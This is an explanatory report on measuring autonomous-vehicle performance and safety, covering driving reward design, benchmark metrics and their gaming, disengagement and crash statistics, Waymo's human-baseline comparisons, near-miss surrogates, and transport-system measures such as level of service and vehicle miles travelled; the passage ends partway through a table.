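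The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives points for distance travelled only when the car is going in the correct direction, so it can't earn them by driving the wrong way. But it still rewards speed, up to 80 km/h, and penalises distance from the lane centre. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists another reward in use, a small bonus for every moment without a collision, which a car could keep earning indefinitely while parked.

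Some researchers now have language models write the reward formula. The system in *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) generates reward terms and judges them by how often the trained car completes its task, because the true reward usually can't be observed. This saves labour, but somebody still has to define success. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) objects that such methods still reduce everything to a single number, and proposes ordering the aims by priority instead.

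### Distance from a human path

The scores researchers use to compare finished planners raise the same problem as rewards. The easiest method is open-loop testing, in which the software receives recorded sensor data and plans a path, and the testers measure how far that path is from the one the human driver took. The software's plan does not affect the rest of the recording. In closed-loop testing, the software controls a real or simulated car, so its actions change what happens next.

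If the recorded driver waited behind the delivery van, a plan to go round it safely might end 15 metres from where the driver stayed and be scored as a large error, while a plan to creep forward into the courier would have an error of only one metre. Open-loop testing also hides drift, because the next recorded image shows the road from the human driver's position, even if the software would have steered elsewhere. In closed-loop testing, a car that steers slightly wrong has to recover from wherever it ends up.

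Evidence that open-loop error predicts closed-loop driving poorly goes back several years. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes an experiment by Codevilla and colleagues with 45 driving models, in which even the best open-loop measures only loosely predicted closed-loop performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven newer planners. The planner with the smallest path error had the second-worst closed-loop score, 37.7 out of 100, while the best planner scored 65.9 with a larger error. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and score, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. Recalculating the correlation from the paper's table gives about −0.14. Seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but researchers can't rely on path error to choose between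 different designs.

Wang and colleagues also cite a simple network that achieved leading open-loop results on a standard dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration. Most cars continue roughly as they were going, so a planner can stay close to the human path without knowing what is on the road. Open-loop error is still useful for comparing versions of one design. A Waymo team found that, within a single family of models, closed-loop failures fell predictably as open-loop error fell.

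### Composite scores as training targets

NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded drives, scores plans by their consequences instead of their distance from a human path. The software plans four seconds of driving and a simulated car carries out the plan, while everybody else repeats their recorded movements. The first version calculates its score, called PDMS, as follows:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

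$NC$ is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it causes any other collision. $DAC$ is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. The other terms, also between 0 and 1, are progress ($EP$), time-to-collision ($TTC$) and comfort ($C$). A plan scores 0.83 if it makes only 60% of the possible progress but is otherwise perfect.

Multiplication prevents a planner from using faster progress to make up for a serious collision, which corrects one of the worst faults in the older rewards. But *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that training directly on this kind of score can be unstable, because any serious violation reduces the reward to zero and leaves the software little to learn from.

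NAVSIM measures progress against a simple rule-based planner. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain in *When the Score Becomes the Target* that a plan with no serious violation gets full marks for progress if neither it nor the rule-based planner would move more than five metres. A car that waits behind the van could therefore get full marks for progress. The test also ends after four seconds, and going round the van takes five.

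The first version gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. Zhu and colleagues shifted plans sideways so that the car drove against the direction of its lane for 8.8 metres on average, and kept everything else nearly the same. Across 42 pairs of original and shifted plans, the average score changed by about 0.00002. The second version adds penalties for driving in the wrong direction and running red lights, and terms for keeping to the lane and driving smoothly. It also excuses a violation if the human driver in the recording committed it too, which allows both sensible local exceptions and bad habits. Neither version has a term for the speed limit or for the delay a car causes to others.

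The score for nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark, includes speed-limit compliance, progress, comfort and staying on the road. The comfort term depends only on whether the motion stays below certain limits. Zhu and colleagues found that one planner's nuPlan score improved after reinforcement learning. The planner's peak jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) also increased, but its comfort score hardly changed.

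NAVSIM's first score predicts closed-loop driving much better than path error does. Across eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA. The main exception was SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM, with the best marks for avoiding collisions, but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the version of Bench2Drive they used leaves those penalties out of the main score.

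Closed-loop scores also contain trade-offs. Bench2Drive multiplies the percentage of the route completed by 0.5 for each collision with a pedestrian. A car that finishes its route after hitting one pedestrian therefore scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway without harming anyone. Applying Knox and colleagues' second check would reveal this problem.

Such trade-offs and omissions matter more now that developers use benchmark scores as rewards. Zhu and colleagues compared planners before and after training with these rewards. The smaller version of one planner, ReCogDrive, raised its NAVSIM score from 0.863 to 0.905, but its compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967 and its planned paths became much more jittery. Another planner, NoRD, improved both its score and its compliance with driving direction, so training on an incomplete score doesn't always make the omitted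 behaviour worse.

The gains can also depend on the simulator. NAVSIM passes each plan through a steering and speed controller, which smooths it. Zhu and colleagues tested planners in closed loop on 288 difficult scenes, first with such a controller and then with the car following each plan exactly. After reinforcement learning, the score of a planner called Qwen-Drive rose from 0.70 to 0.83 with the controller. Without it, the score fell from 0.79 to 0.40, and the number of times the car left the road rose from 26 to 111. Both versions of ReCogDrive also improved with the controller and got worse without it, while NoRD and one other planner improved in both tests. The controller may have hidden erratic plans during training, but the experiment doesn't establish this. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends testing planners both on recorded drives and in a simulator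 where other traffic reacts.

### Learning the objective

Designers who find it hard to write down a good reward could try to learn one from people. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded driving and looks for a reward under which that driving would score well. For example, if drivers usually wait about 30 seconds before crossing a solid line to pass a van, the learned reward might penalize crossing the line about as much as 30 seconds of delay.

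This assumes that the drivers pursued a consistent aim and did it well. It would misinterpret a driver who waited 30 seconds because they were looking at their phone. Knox and colleagues add that the traditional methods learn only the weights, so a designer still has to list the terms. Using a neural network can remove the need for a list, but nobody can fully check what it has learned without already knowing the right answer.

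Recordings also show only one of the acceptable responses to each scene. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran two expert driving programs three times each through the same emergency-braking scenario, and the programs braked at markedly different points. Their planner imitates the expert's path but scores a range of speeds separately for collisions, red lights and stop signs. The user can then choose any speed that passes all three tests, though the designers still choose the tests and the pass marks.

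A second approach asks people to compare pairs of drives and fits a reward to their answers. A common version assumes that the probability of somebody preferring drive A to drive B is:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_A - G_B)}}$$

If drive A scores 2 points more than drive B, people should prefer A 88% of the time. Comparing two drives is easier than choosing weights, and learning from comparisons suits qualities such as smoothness that people recognise but can't easily define. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) combined rewards written by a language model with preference judgements from a vision-language model and feedback from people. The resulting racing software was competitive with a champion-level system, but the game has no pedestrians or passengers.

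Preferences are much less informative about rare harms. Nobody can tell from two uneventful clips which car crashes once in a million kilometres and which once in ten million. The learned reward also depends on whom the developer asks, since passengers and cyclists may disagree about how closely a car should pass a bicycle. If the training data come from an existing score, the learned reward can have the same gaps as that score. *DriveReward* (2026) describes a model that predicts the NAVSIM score as a training reward. It also reports tests of adding a predicted legality score, which may fill some of those gaps.

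In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a third approach, inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. The software assumes that the reward produced good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind, and considers all the aims that would explain this. Suppose the designer wrote and tested a reward on roads without school buses. Taken literally, the reward would score the car the same whether or not it passed a stopped school bus. Under inverse reward design, the software would treat passing as possibly unacceptable and could choose a cautious action instead.

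This is a better response to a missing term than ignoring the omission, but it assumes that the software can tell a school bus from other vehicles and that the designer's intended aim is among those it considers. The software also needs a safe way to be cautious. Stopping is usually safe beside a school bus, but the Waymo cars that waited for confirmation during San Francisco's blackout added to the congestion.

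Knox and colleagues also suggest writing the reward in money, so that people can inspect the weights. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, ten minutes is worth $3.33, and a car that considered only that time and the risk of death would go round the delivery van whenever the risk was below about 1 in 3.5 million. Anyone can question these figures, as they can the assumptions in RSS. But adding them together assumes that a gain to one person can make up for a risk to another, and here the passenger saves the time while the courier bears some of the risk.

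## Crash rates, disengagements and near misses as measures of safety

A rule that tells the car to go around the delivery van whenever the risk of death is below 1 in 3.5 million is useful only if somebody can measure that risk. Deaths are too rare for anyone to measure it by watching cars pass vans. Companies and regulators therefore count more frequent events, such as takeovers by test drivers, minor crashes and near misses, and use the counts as proxies for safety. Any of these counts can fall without the car becoming safer.

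### Disengagements

A disengagement is a switch from automated driving to human control during a test. From 2014, California required companies testing on its roads to report their disengagements every year. Under the California Code of Regulations, a switch counted as a disengagement if the technology failed or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately.

The number of disengagements is a proxy for how often the car would have got into trouble on its own. It works reasonably well for tracking one company over time. Google's cars went from 785 miles per disengagement of one type in late 2014 to 5,318 a year later, according to Automotive Fleet, and some of that improvement was surely real.

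Comparing companies is much harder. The parts maker Delphi had 178 disengagements in 3,125 miles, or one every 18 miles, according to *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. Google's figure is 300 times Delphi's, but this doesn't show that its cars are 300 times better, because Google's figure covers only one type of event and the two companies drove different routes.

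Applying the definition also takes judgement. Suppose two companies' cars each drift towards a traffic cone. One test driver takes over at once, while the other waits to see whether the car corrects itself, which it does. The first company reports a disengagement and the second doesn't, although the second took the greater risk. The causes are also hard to compare, because the form for California DMV's *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* let companies describe them in their own words. Of the 341 disengagements in Google's first report, 272 were technology failures, a category that ranged from broken wires to odd sensor readings, according to Consumer Watchdog. Test drivers initiated the other 69 for safety reasons.

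A company can improve its disengagement rate without changing its software, by changing where it tests. Suppose its cars average one disengagement every 50 miles in the city and one every 500 miles on the motorway. If they drive 500 miles in each setting, they will average 11 disengagements, or one every 91 miles. If they drive 900 of the 1,000 miles on the motorway, they will average 3.8, or one every 263 miles.

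The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) describes disengagement reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". It also notes that companies did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, so a company that moved its best cars from testing into commercial service removed them from the disengagement count.

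Disengagement reports are more useful for finding out what goes wrong than for scoring safety. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used them to classify the causes of disengagements, which doesn't require the totals to be comparable. As a safety score, the number of disengagements fails a test proposed in *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018), which requires measures to be valid, feasible, reliable and "non-manipulatable". The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, produced that report at the request of Uber's self-driving group.

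### What California requires now

California dropped disengagement reports from the regulations it adopted on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the change, and a briefing for legislators, California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), gives the details. Companies must now report:

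- failures of the driving system that make a test driver take over;
- immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until somebody retrieves it or drives it away, in person or remotely;
- hard braking, meaning a loss of at least 3 metres a second while braking at more than 5 m/s² for half a second or longer, on roads with limits of 35 miles an hour or more;
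- the miles they drive;
- crashes, in the format that the federal government uses.

These measures are better because most describe what the car did instead of what a test driver feared it might do. The braking reports must state what kind of object triggered the braking, which should help distinguish an emergency stop for a child from one for a plastic bag. Regulators have good reason to care about braking, since 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the department from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

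The new counts still have gaps. Braking at 4.9 m/s² does not count as hard braking, however often a car does it. Braking on a street with a 25 mph limit does not count either, and much of San Francisco has that limit. Companies must report hard braking only for vehicles under a testing permit, which exempts Waymo's commercial service. The definition of immobilisation leaves out cars that eventually free themselves. A Waymo that blocked a junction during San Francisco's blackout while waiting for a remote worker's answer, then drove off by itself, would not have counted.

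### How many miles are enough

Crashes are closer to what people care about than disengagements, and deaths are closer still, but they take far longer to accumulate. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far automated vehicles would have to drive without killing anyone to show that they are no more dangerous than human drivers.

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. If a car has that death rate, the probability $F$ of a death in any one mile is 0.0000000109, and the probability $R$ of no death in that mile is $1 - F$. If the miles are independent, the probability of driving $n$ miles without a death is $R^n$.

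A short run without a death proves little, because a dangerous car could manage it by luck. To be 95% confident, the run must be long enough that a car with the human death rate would have at most a 5% chance of completing it:

$$R^n = 1 - C \quad\text{so}\quad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

Here $C$ is the confidence level, 0.95, so the numerator is $\ln(0.05)$, or about −3.0. The denominator is almost exactly $-F$, because $F$ is tiny. Dividing 3.0 by 0.0000000109 gives about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

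This is a minimum, since it assumes no deaths occur. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Measuring the death rate itself to within 20% would require 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

The required mileage also depends on the benchmark fatality rate. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, cite a more recent American rate of about one death per 74 million miles. This is higher than the 2013 rate and would reduce the required mileage to about 222 million miles.

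By the same arithmetic, California's testing requirement covers too few miles to show that an automated car crashes as rarely as a human driver. A company must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it can test an ordinary car without one. If the car has no crashes in that distance, the company can be 95% confident that it crashes less than once every 17,000 miles. Kalra and Paddock estimate that human drivers have a crash, including unreported ones, about once every 262,000 miles.

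A car could therefore pass the 50,000-mile test while crashing 15 times as often as people do, so the test can only screen out bad systems.

### Waymo's cars and human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo. Other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

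Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The intervals below come from a standard Poisson calculation on the crash counts.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
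| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

The reductions vary by crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96%, but front-to-rear crashes fell by 48%. The latest peer-reviewed version of the comparison, which Kusano and colleagues published in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports its main results, including 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians.

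The intervals allow for chance but not for mistakes in the human baseline, which takes several adjustments to build. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding those on freeways. It then weights each part of a county by how much its own cars drive there. For example, if human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown, their average is 3.2. If Waymo does three fifths of its driving downtown, its crash rate should be compared with a human rate of 5.6 instead.

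People also fail to report many crashes, whereas federal rules require Waymo to report even minor ones. Waymo uses a federal estimate that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to police, and raises the human injury rate by about half to compensate. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious injuries or for crashes that deploy airbags, which probably makes those comparisons conservative.

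The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. To account for underreporting, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in the preprint *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 159 of 736 crashes across several companies.

Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%). The researchers judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64.

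### Disputes about the human baseline

The two studies' results point in the same direction, but their baselines differ. In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Underreporting explains a factor of only about 1.5 in this roughly fivefold gap. Much of the rest probably arises because Waymo weighted its baseline towards dense streets, while Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area.

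The choice of baseline affects how large the benefit is more than whether there is one. Waymo puts its rate in San Francisco at 0.67, which is 90% below its baseline. That rate is still 47% below Teoh and colleagues' baseline, even though the comparison is unfair to Waymo because its rate includes minor injuries that human drivers would not have reported.

Koopman and Widen raise a different problem, which they call a risk subsidy. Suppose that over some distance, people in ordinary cars have 100 crashes, people in new cars with automatic emergency braking have 80, and an automated driver in the same new cars has 90. The automated driver has 10% fewer crashes than people in ordinary cars, but more than people driving the same new cars.

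A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer equipment seems to explain only a little of the benefit, though Waymo's involvement means the study wasn't independent.

Robotaxis also drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In Teoh and colleagues' study, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos had nobody inside. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anybody in the crash, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, fell by as much as injuries did. This defends the overall result well, but empty cars may still account for part of the fall in injuries.

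The average human crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Comparing Waymo with this average shows whether its cars are safer than the current mix of drivers, but not whether they drive as well as a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues consider both questions legitimate, and add that crashing less often than humans does not by itself make a deployment "safe". The results apply only to the company, places and roads studied. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president calls the cars safer "on a limited scale".

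### What the figures show about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. At the human rate in the same areas, about 1.1 would be expected, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none.

At that human rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would produce about six fatal crashes. According to the California State Assembly's briefing, two deaths have been reported to the federal regulator since 2021, across all companies. Even if both involved Waymo's driverless cars, two is well below six. But a fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. The human rate is also only a rough match for the streets where Waymo drives.

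Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it offers simulations as indirect evidence. In simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These simulations test whether the software avoids the fatal mistakes that people make, but they can't show how often it would make fatal mistakes of its own.

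The fall in serious injuries makes it reasonable to expect fewer deaths from Waymo's cars, but nobody has yet measured a reduction in deaths. Koopman and Widen warn against using minor crashes to predict deaths, partly because one faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across a fleet before the company withdrew it. The mileage formula assumes that failures are independent, which would not be true of failures caused by a shared software fault.

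### Near misses and time-to-collision

Surrogate safety measures count near misses, or moments when road users come dangerously close, as a proxy for crash risk. Their great advantage is that these events happen more often than crashes, so their rate can be estimated more precisely. By Kalra and Paddock's method, 69 crashes give a crash rate to within about 24%, while 761 near misses give a near-miss rate to within about 7%.

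The most common surrogate is time-to-collision, which the MakSafe program also checks. A car travelling at 12 metres a second, 6 metres behind one travelling at 8 metres a second, has a time-to-collision of 1.5 seconds. A researcher who counts anything under 2 seconds as a near miss would count this as one.

If the same car is instead 18 metres from the stationary delivery van, the time-to-collision is again 1.5 seconds, but the danger is much greater. If the driver takes a second to react, the car behind the moving vehicle can avoid a crash by braking at 4 m/s², while the car approaching the van would have to brake at 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide.

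The evidence that near misses predict crashes is encouraging but limited. In 2010, Guo and colleagues analysed an American study that had recorded about 100 cars for a year. They found that near misses and crashes tended to occur together, but relying on near misses underestimated how much factors such as distraction raise crash risk.

Those were human drivers, and the relationship may differ for software. An automated car with quick reactions could follow closely and record many near misses but few crashes. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian, its own sensors record no near miss before it hits them. Developers can also reduce near misses without reducing the crashes that matter, for example by leaving longer gaps on motorways while the car still misjudges children near parked cars. A surrogate therefore needs checking against crashes for each system, and again after major updates.

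### A model driver and the Santa Monica collision

Researchers can also ask what a good human driver would have done in a particular crash. They reconstruct the scene, replace the automated car with a simulated driver, estimate when that driver would have noticed the danger and reacted, and compare the results. Waymo's reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), is sober and looking in the right direction, which is a higher standard than the average driver.

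In January 2026 a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14, according to its model. The Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* quotes the company as saying the collision demonstrated the "material safety benefit" of its technology.

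The claim is plausible, but it depends on a small difference in timing. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 miles an hour takes 3.2 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 takes 1.2. At 17 miles an hour, the car covers the 2-metre difference in about a quarter of a second, so the whole benefit comes from braking that much earlier. A slightly quicker model driver would have reduced the benefit.

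The comparison also seems to assume both drivers were initially going 17 miles an hour. A careful person passing double-parked cars outside a school might have been going 10. With the same reaction time and brakes as Waymo's model driver, that person would have stopped before reaching the child. The model tests how well the car reacted once the child appeared, but not whether it should have been going more slowly beforehand.

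The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration took up the second question, saying it would examine whether the car had been cautious enough so close to a school at drop-off time. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation. Opening an investigation is not a finding of fault, but the question shows why a reference driver needs a specified approach speed as well as a reaction time. Britain's benchmark of a careful and competent driver would raise the same issue.

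### Lower averages and unequal risks

In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed that regulators license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, a condition known as a positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen accept this condition as necessary but argue that it isn't enough.

Automated vehicles can reduce total deaths while transferring risk from one group of road users to another. In an example from the researcher Noah Goodall, an automated vehicle kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but pedestrians bear a new risk so that people in cars can be safer. A 2020 European Commission report recommended that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls.

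Waymo's figures show no sign of such a transfer to pedestrians or cyclists as groups. The cyclist crash rate in Teoh and colleagues' study was 19% higher than for human drivers, but this is based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's larger dataset shows a clear reduction. Neither study can rule out a transfer to smaller groups, such as wheelchair users or children getting off school buses, because the published categories don't separate them.

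Koopman and Widen's other main objection concerns negligence, which means failing to take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would. They imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, but causes all the remaining deaths by rolling through stop signs. A human driver who killed somebody that way could not defend himself by pointing to years of safe driving. By the same reasoning, Waymo's low injury rate doesn't excuse its cars for passing stopped school buses, even if none of them hit a child.

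The opposing argument is that delay leads to more deaths. Kalra and Groves argued in a 2017 RAND study that deploying cars when they are only 10% safer than human drivers would prevent more deaths than waiting until they are much better. Waymo cites this research and estimates that its own cars, which drive more than 4 million miles a week, prevent one serious-injury crash about every eight days. On that estimate, grounding the whole fleet for a month would lead to three or four more such crashes if average human drivers drove all those miles instead.

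This is a strong argument against waiting for perfect cars, but it gives little reason not to correct a particular fault. If Waymo kept its cars away from schools at drop-off time, and this removed 2% of their miles (an invented share), there would be one extra serious-injury crash about every 13 months by the same estimate. That probably overstates the increase, because most of those passengers could still ride to a corner a few streets away.

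## Measuring effects on the whole transport system

Crash rates are averages per mile, so they can't show whether a fleet drives too many miles or how it affects people who never ride in it. The car waiting behind the delivery van may injure nobody and still hold up a bus. Traffic engineers had to measure such effects long before automated vehicles existed, and one of their measures for decades influenced what Americans built.

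### A grade for delay

Level of service is a letter grade from A to F for how freely traffic moves. The *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American reference on how much traffic a road can carry, introduced it in 1965. At a junction with signals, the grade depends on the average delay per vehicle. A delay of up to 10 seconds is an A, 35 to 55 seconds is a D, and more than 80 seconds is an F.

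The grade is a sensible guide for timing a signal, but it caused trouble when public agencies began to judge building projects by it. The California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 requires agencies to study a project's significant effects on the environment and reduce them where they can. Many agencies counted a worse grade at a nearby junction as one of those effects.

Suppose drivers at a city junction wait 50 seconds on average, which is a D, and a proposed block of flats beside a railway station would raise this to 57 seconds, an E. The developer would have to shrink the building or pay for a remedy, typically an extra turning lane. If the developer built the same flats on farmland 25 miles away, the residents' cars would spread over many quiet junctions and no grade would change, although the residents would drive several times as far. Level of service therefore favoured wider roads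 in cities and new homes outside them.

The grade also averages delay over vehicles instead of people. For example, a new bus lane might cut delay at a signal by 30 seconds for a bus with 40 passengers and add 15 seconds for each of 20 cars carrying one person. Average delay would rise by 13 seconds per vehicle, which could lower the grade, but fall by 15 seconds per person. Cycle lanes had a similar problem. In 2006 a court stopped San Francisco from carrying out its bicycle plan until the city had studied the environmental effects, which included delay to cars. The city could not fully resume the work until 2010.

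### Counting miles instead

California changed the test with Senate Bill 743, passed in 2013 and applied statewide from July 2020. Agencies may no longer treat delay to drivers as an environmental effect in these reviews. The state's guidelines replaced it with vehicle miles travelled, the total distance driven because of a project. For housing, the state suggests a threshold of 15% below the existing average per resident. If people in a region drive an average of 20 miles a day, the threshold is 17 miles. The flats by the station would pass if their residents drove 12 miles a day, and the houses on the farmland would fail if their residents drove 30, which is the opposite of the result under level of service.

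The case for the change rests partly on induced demand, the extra travel people do because travel has become easier. An engineer who assumes that traffic will stay the same will predict that widening a road reduces delay. In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), the economists Duranton and Turner compared American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003, and found that driving on interstates grew roughly in proportion to the length of their lanes, so a city with 10% more lane-kilometres had about 10% more driving on them. Cities that expect more traffic may build more lanes, which would produce the same pattern. To account for this, the economists used old maps, including a 1947 plan for the highway network and the railway routes of 1898, which influenced where highways went but could hardly reflect the traffic of the 1990s. The result held up.

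Software could add road capacity without new lanes, for instance by letting cars follow each other more closely. Gilbert warns that even electric automated vehicles could increase greenhouse gas emissions if they made traffic efficient enough for the roads to hold twice as many cars. Duranton and Turner's result gives this concern some empirical support, though no city in their data doubled its road capacity suddenly.

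Vehicle miles travelled has critics too. A mile in an electric car counts the same as a mile in an old diesel, so the measure tracks emissions less well each year, though it still tracks wear, crashes and the space cars take up. The state's guidance applies it to cars and light trucks but not lorries. Housing campaigners object that it penalises building on cheaper land at the edge of cities. In 2018 a group of civil rights leaders called The Two Hundred sued the state, partly over this, arguing that such rules would make homes less affordable for Black and Latino families.

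An economist would add that the measure leaves out the benefits of travel. The people who fill a new lane are going somewhere they want to go, and a city where nobody travelled would get a perfect score. This is a serious objection to treating fewer miles as a goal in itself, but a weaker one to California's use of the measure, which is to compare sites where the same homes could be built.

### Six categories of externality

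In his dissertation, Gilbert proposed measures of this kind for automated fleets. He compared the developers of these vehicles to development economists, who once judged a country's progress mainly by its gross domestic product. The Human Development Index offered them an alternative that combines life expectancy, education and the standard of living. Gilbert wants a similar "AV Development Index" for fleets. This is more ambitious than an annual report, because he intends the routing software to optimise the index's components.

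The components would measure externalities, which are effects of a vehicle's operation on people not involved in the trip. Gilbert sorts these into six categories. For five of them, he gives one measure for the short term, when the fleet adapts to its existing surroundings, and one for the long term, when people and businesses adapt to the fleet.

| Category | Short-term measure | Long-term measure |
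|---|---|---|
| Physical and economic mobility | Homes from which people would choose a healthy food shop | Where people decide to live |
| Environmental effects | Exhaust released near people | Carbon dioxide, including from induced trips |
| Local community needs | Shops that a pedestrian gets to in an open-air market | People who still find the market worth visiting |
| Infrastructure | Discomfort and risk on the roads the fleet uses | The same, after the fleet has worn the roads down |
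| Private economic activities | Customers who can reach a business quickly enough | Where businesses survive |
| Traffic laws | None | None |

He treats traffic laws as a way to control the other effects, for example through new pick-up points or zones where pedestrians have different rights.

The models are deliberately simple. In the exhaust model, a car incurs a penalty every second for each person nearby, inversely proportional to the square of that person's distance. One person 5 metres from the exhaust pipe counts as much as 100 people at 50 metres. A routing program that minimised the penalty would send petrol cars away from busy streets, and Gilbert argues that even a poor measure is useful if it has this effect.

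The model of road wear shows why he wants two time horizons. A fleet that always picks the smoothest road will wear that road down until another is smoother, then switch. Every trip is as comfortable as possible, but eventually all the roads need repair at once. A program that planned over a longer period would send some trips over rougher roads now so that the roads could be repaired in turn.

In his later work with Snoswell and others, Gilbert sorted the open problems by how well people understand and agree on them. He describes a problem as technical if somebody only has to implement and control something, such as a vehicle's direct effect on air quality. A problem is sociotechnical if somebody still has to elaborate or justify the control. Induced demand seems to be sociotechnical, since he thinks researchers could define measures for its ecological, fiscal and social sides but still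 have work to do. Social problems have no clear definition because people have not reached a consensus. Cobalt mining for the vehicles' batteries is probably a social problem, and Gilbert suggests rethinking supply chains instead of looking for a metric.

This division improves on the 2021 list, which gave a formula for almost everything. But someone still has to decide which problems are purely technical. Exhaust is not, because routing cars away from crowded streets moves the fumes to the people who live on empty ones.

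### When a trip becomes worth taking

Gilbert models induced demand with a single condition. People have a list of trips they might take, and they take one if:

$$u \ge t\,\alpha + f$$

Here $u$ is the value of the trip to the passenger, $t$ is how long it takes, $\alpha$ is the cost to the passenger of an hour in the car, and $f$ is the fare. Carbon dioxide emissions are then proportional to the total length of the trips people take.

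The important quantity is $\alpha$. Gilbert expects it to fall because people in a driverless car might sleep or work instead of driving, which is tiring. As an example, suppose a passenger has three possible trips of 10 km, worth 13, 9 and 6 to them. Each trip takes half an hour and has a fare of 2.

| Cost of an hour in the car | Cost of each trip | Trips taken | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | The one worth 13 | 10 km |
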